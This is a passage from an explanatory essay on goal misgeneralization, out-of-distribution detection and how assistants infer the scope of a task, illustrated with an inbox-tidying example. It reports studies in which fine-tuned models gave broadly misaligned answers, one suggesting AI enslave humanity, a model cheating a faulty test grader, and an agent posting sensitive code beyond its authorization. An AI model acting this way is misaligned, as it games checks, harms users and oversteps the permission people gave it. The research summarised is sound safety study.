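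which means that every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels do distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can return this one.

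Suppose one training mailbox in 1,000 contains a newsletter that its owner wanted to keep. An assistant that wrongly archives all bulk mail then loses at most 0.001 of the available reward, and training may never correct it. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. The CoinRun results suggest that a small share of the right examples can be enough to prevent such errors in practice, but someone first has to know which examples to include.

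### Wrong goal, wrong reward or lack of skill

A badly written reward or a lack of skill can also make an agent miss the coin:

| Cause | What the agent does in a new level | Training reward it would earn there |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization: training rewarded the coin | Passes the coin and reaches the end | None |
| Badly written reward: training rewarded reaching the end | Passes the coin and reaches the end | Full |
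| Lack of skill | Falls into the lava or gets stuck | None |

The first two agents behave identically, but they differ in whether that behaviour would be a mistake under the training reward if it were applied in the new level. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from lack of skill by asking whether the system could do the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little extra training.

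Skill can make the outcome worse when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

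The distinction is harder to draw in real systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward itself was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together. To fix the behaviour, a developer has to find out what caused it, since correcting the reward won't help if the reward was already right.

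Goal misgeneralization can also cause underreach, and a few examples in a prompt are enough to produce it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, ten example dialogues about working out expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model's role was to ask for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to work out $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. All ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering". Similarly, if every example session shown to a mail assistant includes a question to the user, the assistant may learn to ask one even when it doesn't need to.

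### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

Developers often adapt a language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may expect this to change the model's behavior only on the subject of those examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an exception they first reported in 2025.

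Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary of their paper, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

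The control experiments help explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the requests presented as educational. Insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The original examples plausibly fitted two hypotheses, "write insecure code" and "harm the person you are helping". When the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, the same answer is helpful, so it no longer supports the second hypothesis.

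A learner that followed the size principle would have settled on the narrow hypothesis, because all 6,000 examples were about code. The fine-tuned model partly distinguished code from other requests, since it misbehaved much more often in code. But ordinary fine-tuning only rewards matching the examples, so it doesn't stop the same change from affecting other answers.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that a measure of deception rose by 23.1 percentage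 points and a general measure of misalignment by 13.4. It also tested open models ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, with two random seeds each, and got mixed results. So a developer can't assume that a narrow change will stay narrow, or that it will spread.

### How far a trained trait spreads

When the Betley paper appeared in January 2026, it was unclear how the behaviour spread from one task to another, as Nature Asia noted. Two studies from late 2026 made the extent of the spread more predictable.

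*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the context of training affects whether a behaviour spreads. It begins with a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors in a chatbot's "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot started mentioning goblins under other personas too. The paper proposes that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when nobody gives it a role, and that this persona influences its behaviour in every role. Training in a context close to the default changes something that all contexts share, so the behaviour spreads. If the context is far from the default, the behaviour is more likely to stay in that context.

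To test this, they fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and agreeing with users' wrong answers. They trained each behaviour under 15 different *system prompts*, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured *narrowness*, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, one model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins 56.0% of the time under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points.

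Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the later generalization tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

This correlation could have another cause, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text in a "playful mentor" role just as it would with no role. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests in that role, the cheating spread completely beyond the role, with a narrowness of −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

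Earlier training on an unrelated behaviour can have a similar effect. Teaching a model to mention goblins with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of later training in sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points. How far a permission spreads can therefore depend on the model's earlier training as well as on the examples of the permission itself. Zhao and colleagues caution that distance from the default predicts only which contexts will spread a behaviour more than others, and that they tested only fixed system prompts. Context that builds up over a conversation may work differently.

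Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at the spread between subjects. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice on others, such as DIY. They also did this for sycophancy. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the trait on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another, the results roughly followed

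$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale the relationship is a straight line with slope $\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.5, a trait that appeared in 50% of answers on the training subject would appear in about 16% on the other, and one that appeared in 90% would appear in about 36%.

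For medicine and DIY, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across all the models and training settings. When the researchers left a model out while fitting the line, the line typically accounted for 67% of that model's variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of only 0.16 between one pair of subjects, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

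Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights or limiting the number of adjustable parameters, mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by making them learn less of the trait. Changing only the last three layers did better. In the medicine and DIY test, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Sycophancy, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject whichever layers the researchers changed.

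These lines could help a developer who has already measured both subjects in other models. If a mail assistant deletes shopping mail too freely, the developer could estimate how often it will do the same with work mail. But the estimate needs a line fitted to that pair of subjects, so the developer can't use it for a kind of mail that nobody thought to test.

### Permissions that spread and restrictions that do not

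Training can teach a model too wide a permission, so that it uses a shortcut learned in one setting even where its instructions forbid it. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any program that defined its own empty test. The model ended up cheating in this way 49.8% of the time under the training prompt and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it.

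Zhao and colleagues reduced the cheating to at most 0.2% by adding a penalty for changing how the model behaves with no system prompt. The model kept most of its improvement in programming. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model to mention goblins under one prompt. The same approach mostly confined the mentions to that prompt, reducing the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%.

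Training can also teach a restriction that depends on incidental features of the context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on data with various proportions of insecure code. They gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the prompt resembled the training data, for example by including a code template. Mentioning a Python programmer had a smaller effect. A developer who tested such a model only with plain questions could wrongly conclude that it was safe, because its good behaviour partly depended on the absence of code.

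Suppose every training example of a mail assistant asking before it deletes something comes from a law firm's mailbox. The assistant may learn to ask only when the mail looks like legal work, and delete a family's photographs without asking. The narrow generalization that keeps goblins in one persona would be harmful here, because the developer wants this restriction to apply everywhere. Training that makes every behaviour spread less would therefore limit some unwanted permissions but also weaken some restrictions.

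Developers can break such links by varying the context, as the researchers did with the coin, but many features stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. It learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where the user prefers. The mistake could not have shown up in training, because the user's preference had never changed.

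## Recognising a case the examples do not cover

No developer can vary every feature of the training data, so an assistant will sometimes meet a case that its examples leave open. It could still avoid a mistake if it noticed. One sign is that the case is *unfamiliar*, meaning unlike the examples. Another is that the case is *ambiguous*, meaning that the hypotheses which fit the examples disagree about it. These often go together, but an inbox can contain every combination. Here are some messages that might arrive after the user has archived three promotions:

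| | The four hypotheses agree about archiving it | The four hypotheses disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the examples | Another promotion from one of the three shops | A newsletter from one of the three shops, with the same logo and layout |
| Looks unlike the examples | A promotion from one of the three shops, sent in Finnish by mistake | A plain-text appeal from a charity |

An assistant that asked only about unfamiliar messages would bother the user about the Finnish promotion, even though archiving it is allowed under all four hypotheses. It would also handle the shop's newsletter without asking, even though archiving that is allowed under only some of them.

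### Scores for unfamiliarity

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different process than the training data. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the existing labels still fit. For example, a promotion is still a promotion after the shop redesigns its emails. In a *semantic shift*, an input fits none of the existing labels, such as a charity appeal sent to a classifier trained to label only promotions and personal letters.

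Most OOD detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The main scores are:

- **Confidence.** A classifier gives each label $c$ a probability, and the score is the highest of these, $\max_c p(y=c \mid x)$. The detector flags inputs for which even the best label has a low probability.
- **Distance in feature space.** Before choosing a label, a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$. The detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the features vary. It then finds the distance to the nearest class,
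$$\min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$
This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to a difference in a direction where the training examples hardly vary.
- **Density.** A generative model estimates $p(x)$, which is how probable the input would be if it came from the same process as the training data. The detector flags inputs with a low density.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these scores measures whether an input is out-of-distribution. Confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its own labels to use. Feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, but the network learned those features for a different task.

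In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random out-of-distribution input as stranger than a random familiar one. Using the Mahalanobis distance as the detector gave an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

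Li and colleagues also estimated how much of this error is unavoidable in networks trained on a thousand kinds of object. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which isn't possible for a real detector because the OOD inputs aren't known in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others. Similarly, the sender's address might separate newsletters from promotions, while only the date separates an expired voucher from a valid one, so a developer can't choose the right features without knowing what the new case will be.

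A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Photographs that contain several objects make it unsure even when they are familiar. When Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images, on average across 14 models. The results were worse for language. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96.3% of familiar examples, but at the same threshold it accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One dataset has the same task with sentences from another source, so accepting its examples may do no harm. The task in the other is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, which the model had never learned to do.

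Li and colleagues show with a simple example that a better density model of the familiar inputs can be worse at detecting OOD inputs, even though density seems the most principled of these scores. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs come from a bell curve centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar inputs far to the left of 0 gives higher numbers a lower density, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible.

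Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the ratio between its probability under the OOD process and its probability under the familiar one. Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios of this kind as a principled method in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. But calculating the ratio requires some description of the OOD inputs, which may be as hard to provide as the full list of poisons that the trainers in the burrito example could not write.

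### Attempts to improve the scores

One common remedy is *outlier exposure*, which adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered versions of familiar images, because the network had learned to be unsure about too many images. A mail assistant trained this way might notice charity appeals more often but might also stop recognising a shop's promotions after a redesign.

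Adding a label for "something else" worked only for things similar to the examples of that label. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It did well on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not do well on hamsters and mice.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. On a difficult OOD set, no method using its features could get the error down to 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the features allowed. Newer models have not solved the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduced a new set of OOD images and tested detectors on models that included DINOv3-7B. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, every detector built on a supervised classifier also accepted most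 of the OOD images.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the argument by Li and colleagues, but describes its findings as complementary. It reports that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data in its OOD set, so a detector was penalised for correctly treating that class as familiar. Fixing this raised one AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. Some poor scores therefore come from benchmark errors, and a developer should check for these before rejecting a detector. This doesn't answer the main criticism, because the overlap between cats and dogs wasn't caused by a mislabelled benchmark.

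New cases are much easier to recognise when they are far from the old ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied models trained on a single domain, or subject area. One detector missed only 1.09% of inputs from outside the domain, but 81.21% of inputs from unfamiliar classes within it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long et al., 2024) likewise found that most methods improve as the change in meaning grows. Some methods also flag images that have changed a lot only in appearance, as would happen with the Finnish promotion.

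This is discouraging for an assistant trying to find the limits of its task. A detector would probably notice a chest X-ray among a shop's promotions, but the user is unlikely to care what the assistant does with something so obviously out of place. The difficult cases are newsletters and order confirmations, which come from the same domain as the promotions.

Developers can't assume that a detector will keep working after they change the model, either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in how they were trained. A version's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors worked on it, and many detectors did worse when training departed from the standard recipe.

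### When the examples fit more than one rule

The other problem is noticing when rival rules disagree about a case, which Taylor and colleagues called *inductive ambiguity identification* in their 2016 agenda.

They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well with little training data. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network was just measuring brightness. This may not have happened, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory. Researchers there had prepared microscope slides of different insects on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the insects by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

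Such a network may not register an American tank on a sunny day as unusual, because its training photographs included many American tanks and many sunny days, though never together. A system that tracked both possible rules, one based on brightness and the other on tank type, would find that they disagree about this photograph and could ask for its label. That label would rule out one of the two rules.

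A system that had learned only the brightness rule could ask many questions without discovering its mistake. It would be least certain about pictures of medium brightness, so it might ask about those and learn precisely where to set the brightness cutoff, but not that brightness was the wrong thing to measure. Similarly, a mail assistant that had settled on "bulk mail" could ask whether a message sent to 40 people counts as bulk, when the user meant only promotions.

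*KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows", is a method that uses disagreement directly. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, and gives an answer only if they all agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a person supplies the answer. Suppose the assistant uses this method with the four hypotheses about the inbox:

1. A promotion arrives from a fourth shop. The narrowest hypothesis forbids archiving it and the others permit it, so the assistant asks. The user says yes, which rules out "these three shops".
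2. Later promotions from any shop need no question, because all three remaining hypotheses agree about them.
3. A newsletter arrives and the hypotheses disagree again. The user says no, which leaves only "archive any promotional email".

Every question rules out at least one hypothesis, so narrowing four hypotheses to one takes at most three questions. This is the cautious rule from earlier, except that the assistant can now use the answers to correct itself when it is too cautious.

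Taylor and colleagues point out two obstacles. At the time, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists, and not for neural networks. As with the cautious rule, the assistant can overstep its scope if the true rule is missing from the list. They considered *conformal prediction* as an alternative. It outputs every label that is still plausible, so an ambiguous case gets more than one. The set contains the right label with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. But that frequency holds only if new cases follow much the same pattern as the old ones, and a 5% error rate is too high if a single error could be serious.

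### Training a network to hold rival rules

A neural network normally learns one rule, so it has nothing to compare that rule with. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) offered a way round this. *Diversify and Disambiguate* describes their method, DivDis, with a network learning to tell cows from camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the network could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the new setting, including some of cows on sand. It then works as follows:

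1. The network has one shared body and two or more *heads*, which are small final parts that each give their own answer.
2. Training pushes every head to label the known photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, training pushes the heads towards different answers on the unlabelled photographs.
4. The system ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels a few from the top of the list.
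5. The system keeps the head that got most of these right.

The third step needs some care. If training only rewarded disagreement, one head could learn the background and the other could give the opposite answer on every new photograph. Both would still be looking at the background. DivDis therefore minimises the *mutual information* between the heads' answers $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$, which is how much one answer reveals about the other:

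$$I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the actual pattern of paired answers is from the pattern that independent heads would produce. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. A head that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds agree half the time, and knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always give opposite answers have the maximum mutual information, because either answer can be predicted from the other. An optional term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

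Lee and colleagues tested this on data where the misleading feature predicted the label perfectly. In one set, every training picture of a waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
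| Two networks trained separately, choosing the better one with labels | 36.0% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The obvious way to look for ambiguity is to train several copies of a network and compare them. Different random seeds produce different networks, but here both separately trained copies still relied mostly on the background. DivDis also did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two rival methods did with 128.

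These results date from 2022 and come from networks much smaller than current ones, and most of the methods in the comparison were not designed for such extreme data. The gain was much smaller on a problem that arose naturally. Some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC only from 0.717 to 0.737.

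*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis depends heavily on conditions that a developer may not control. The paper also studied D-BAT, a similar method that pushes its hypotheses to disagree on every unlabelled case. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature matched the true label in half of the unlabelled cases, and D-BAT when it matched in none. Moving away from these proportions reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best reduced it by up to 20 points.

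Adding more hypotheses did not make up for this. On the waterbirds, with the second-best network, the best of two DivDis heads scored 49.4% and the best of five scored 48.4%. Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety alone does not guarantee a useful hypothesis. With 1,000 unlabelled cases, for example, there can be 1,999 hypotheses that all fit the training data and all differ from one another on at least half of the cases, yet none is right more than half the time. A person choosing among them would have no good option. In practice the methods find useful hypotheses because networks already tend to learn certain kinds of feature, and this same inductive bias caused the original problem.

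An assistant tidying an inbox can use the rest of the mailbox as the unlabelled data that DivDis requires. But the three archived promotions it has as examples don't include a message the user chose to keep, so a head could fit them by archiving everything. The mailbox must also contain messages on which the rival rules differ. If every promotion in it came from the same three shops, comparing heads would not show whether the shop matters.

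### Disagreements that nobody cares about

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, treats this as part of a wider problem he calls *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. Daniel Filan's interview with him on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, discusses an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. The AI then sees a picture of a smiling person with "sad" written on it. Armstrong wants it to recognise that its goal could now mean two things, and to produce both candidate interpretations.

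Armstrong admits that counting two candidates is a human judgment. In another example, the training pictures show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled data to find which features vary separately. If the system is given many pictures of a zero above a one, it should distinguish the top digit from the bottom digit, but it needs a different distinction if the left half of a digit has changed.

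Armstrong and colleagues applied this to CoinRun, where the ordinary agent had run to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward. An algorithm then used the agent's observations to produce two candidate goals, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at one picture for each and choose the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it's hard to judge how reliably it would find the right two candidates elsewhere.

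Filan objected to the whole approach. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so any concept could either continue as usual or reverse once the blockchain is longer than it was in any of the examples. Both versions fit all the past data. In an inbox, the same examples could fit "archive promotions" and "archive promotions that arrived before today, and keep all later ones". Every new message arrives after the examples, so an assistant that took such hypotheses seriously would find every one ambiguous.

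Armstrong agreed that the number of possible extensions is huge and always growing, but replied that the number of useful ones is not. A system should ignore a sudden reversal unless there is some hint of it. If a person wanted their bank balance to fall after a certain date, there should be some trace of this in what they say or do. He had also suggested combining the candidate goals cautiously, so that no plausible goal does too badly. Filan pointed out that this can't work when two candidates are exact opposites, and Armstrong accepted that such cases are a problem.

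The reply seems right for the blockchain, but then the assistant can't use disagreement alone to decide when to ask. It needs a prior that makes "keep all promotions from today" very unlikely and "keep promotions whose vouchers are still valid" fairly likely. Both rules depend on a date and could fit the three archived emails. The second is more likely because people have an obvious reason to care whether a voucher is still valid, and the assistant has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the examples.

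### An agent that could ask for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help at the right time once the coin was no longer always at the far right. When it asked, a second agent that had trained on levels with the coin in random places chose the first agent's next move. Each method ran on 1,000 levels.

They first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move. For example, it could ask whenever the probability of its preferred move fell below a value that had been unusually low during training. They tried five such measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help. But the agent made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, even though the coin's position in the middle of the level was what had changed.

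They then used an anomaly detector, which learns what training data normally look like and flags departures. It improved the results when applied to the agent's internal representation of the scene, but barely beat the uncertainty measures when applied to the raw image, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. Asking at random moments did better than all the uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detectors. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because many came early, before the agent had missed the coin.

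So was there a better time to ask, and did the agent have the information to find it? To check, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the new levels themselves to decide when to call for help. This would not be possible in real use, but it shows what a good signal could achieve. Both did far better than the other methods, in different ways:

| What the system could use | How often it asked with a coin present | How often it asked with no coin present |
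|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The system with the raw image had learned to ask about the coin, while the system that relied on the agent's representation mostly asked near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Even with training on the new levels, the second system apparently could not find the coin in the representation. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the agent's training, which never required the agent to represent the coin.

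The supervisor in this experiment also gave the agent only one move at a time. It never told the agent that the coin was the goal, so the agent would have needed the same help on the next level. An assistant that asks whether to archive one newsletter has the same problem unless it uses the answer to revise its hypotheses.

### What a detector cannot flag

The coin and the overlapping cats and dogs show the same limitation. If a system gives two inputs the same features, so that $e(x) = e(x')$, any score computed from those features is also the same for both, and no threshold or formula can separate them. For example, a mail assistant that doesn't represent expiry dates can't tell a valid voucher from an otherwise identical expired one. A detector added to a finished system can't avoid this limitation, but DivDis and the method of Armstrong and colleagues sometimes can, because they go back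 to the original data and learn again.

A modern language model probably represents expiry dates, since it can read them, but that may not be enough. In the number game, GPT-4o had information about the numbers' properties but seemed not to use it. An assistant could likewise represent the fact that a voucher is valid until Sunday without considering any hypothesis in which this matters. A detector based on disagreement would then report no ambiguity.

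Sometimes nothing in a message shows that the examples don't cover it. Suppose the user has archived one shop's promotions for a year and decides on Monday to buy a sofa there. Tuesday's promotion may look exactly like last week's, and every hypothesis based on the archived mail will permit archiving it. To learn that this promotion is different, the assistant would need information from outside the examples, such as a remark the user made about needing a sofa.

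## What instructions and context add to examples

If the user has mentioned needing a sofa, an assistant that remembers the remark can leave Tuesday's promotion in the inbox. Examples nearly always come with some words and a setting, and these can change what the examples mean. In the inbox the words were "carry on like this", which add very little. The user could have said something more useful:

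- "Newsletters too" would widen the scope beyond promotions.
- "Only these shops" would narrow it.
- "I'm clearing out sales that have ended" would reinterpret the examples, because it brings in expiry dates, which none of the four hypotheses mentioned.

The remark about ended sales may be the most valuable of these. An assistant needs no help to weigh the hypotheses it already has, but it may never think of the right one unless somebody mentions it.

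A Bayesian learner can treat the user's words $u$ as further evidence alongside the examples $X$:

$$P(h \mid X, u) \propto P(u \mid h)\,P(X \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Here $P(u \mid h)$ is the probability that someone who intended $h$ would say $u$. The formula assumes that, once we know what the user intends, their choice of words doesn't depend on their choice of examples. With sensible priors, the three archived promotions left "any bulk mail" with a probability of 0.6%. Suppose the user now adds "newsletters too", and people who want only promotions archived are a thousand times less likely to say this than people who want all bulk mail archived. The probability of "any bulk mail" then rises to about 86%, whereas another hundred archived promotions would have lowered it further.

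### Objects, actions, means and duration

Instructions are ambiguous too, and it helps to separate four things that they can leave open:

| What is unclear | In the inbox | Words that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Does a newsletter count? | "Only adverts" |
| Actions | May the assistant delete or unsubscribe as well as archive? | "Don't delete anything" |
| Means | May it set up an automatic filter, or pass the job to another program? | "Go through them one at a time" |
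| Duration | Does the permission end with today's inbox? | "Just this once" |

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a similar request. A user asks the assistant to clean up an inbox by unsubscribing from any newsletters that go unread and deleting "old" promotions from the past six months. The user has named both actions, but it is unclear which emails they apply to. An unread newsletter could be one the user never opens, or one they open and close at once. The promotions could be everything from the past six months or only the older part of it. OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to list the newsletters that have gone unopened for months before it unsubscribes from any, and offer to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. So when an action is hard to undo, doubt about what it applies to can be a reason to check with the user, even if the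 user has stated the action.

Ambiguity about means is easier to miss because the agent may still achieve the result the user wanted. In a test task that Zhang and colleagues built, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The user had authorised it to read the forum but not to post there.

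How long a permission lasts is especially hard to learn from examples, because they all lie in the past and fit a permission that ends today as well as one that never ends. The 2025 Spec handled this by requiring every agreed scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer ran out, the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new scope.

### How the law treats human agents

People have long given vague instructions to human agents, and courts have had to decide what they permitted. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law that is not a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

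An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what the principal has said or done (the principal's "manifestations"). Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a set of notes for law students, points out that the belief must be reasonable and must also rest on the principal's manifestations. An agent who deletes a client's mail because a stranger said the client would like that fails the second requirement, even if the stranger seemed trustworthy.

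*Express authority* covers what the principal spells out. *Implied authority* covers what the principal leaves unsaid but the agent can reasonably infer, including acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook, one person directs another to fix some brakes. The direction covers ordering the parts, because that is necessary for the repair. It doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology, although that might also lead to better brakes. In another of its examples, Pat employs Anne as an auctioneer to sell some goods. Anne may accept bids even if Pat never mentioned them, because that is how auctioneers typically sell things.

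If a mail assistant followed the same rule, it could open a message to find out whether it was a promotion, since it can't archive promotions without identifying them. It could not delete promotions, because archiving already gets them out of the inbox. Whether it could unsubscribe depends on the user's objective. Unsubscribing is an obvious way to reduce incoming mail, but it is neither necessary nor incidental to dealing with the messages already there. The legal rule helps an agent decide which actions it may take once it knows the objective, but the agent can't tell from three archived promotions which objective the user has.

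Under the Restatement, an agent that knows what the principal means by their words should use that meaning. For example, an assistant that knows a user calls every newsletter "junk" could treat "archive the junk" as covering newsletters. An agent without such knowledge should interpret the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context.

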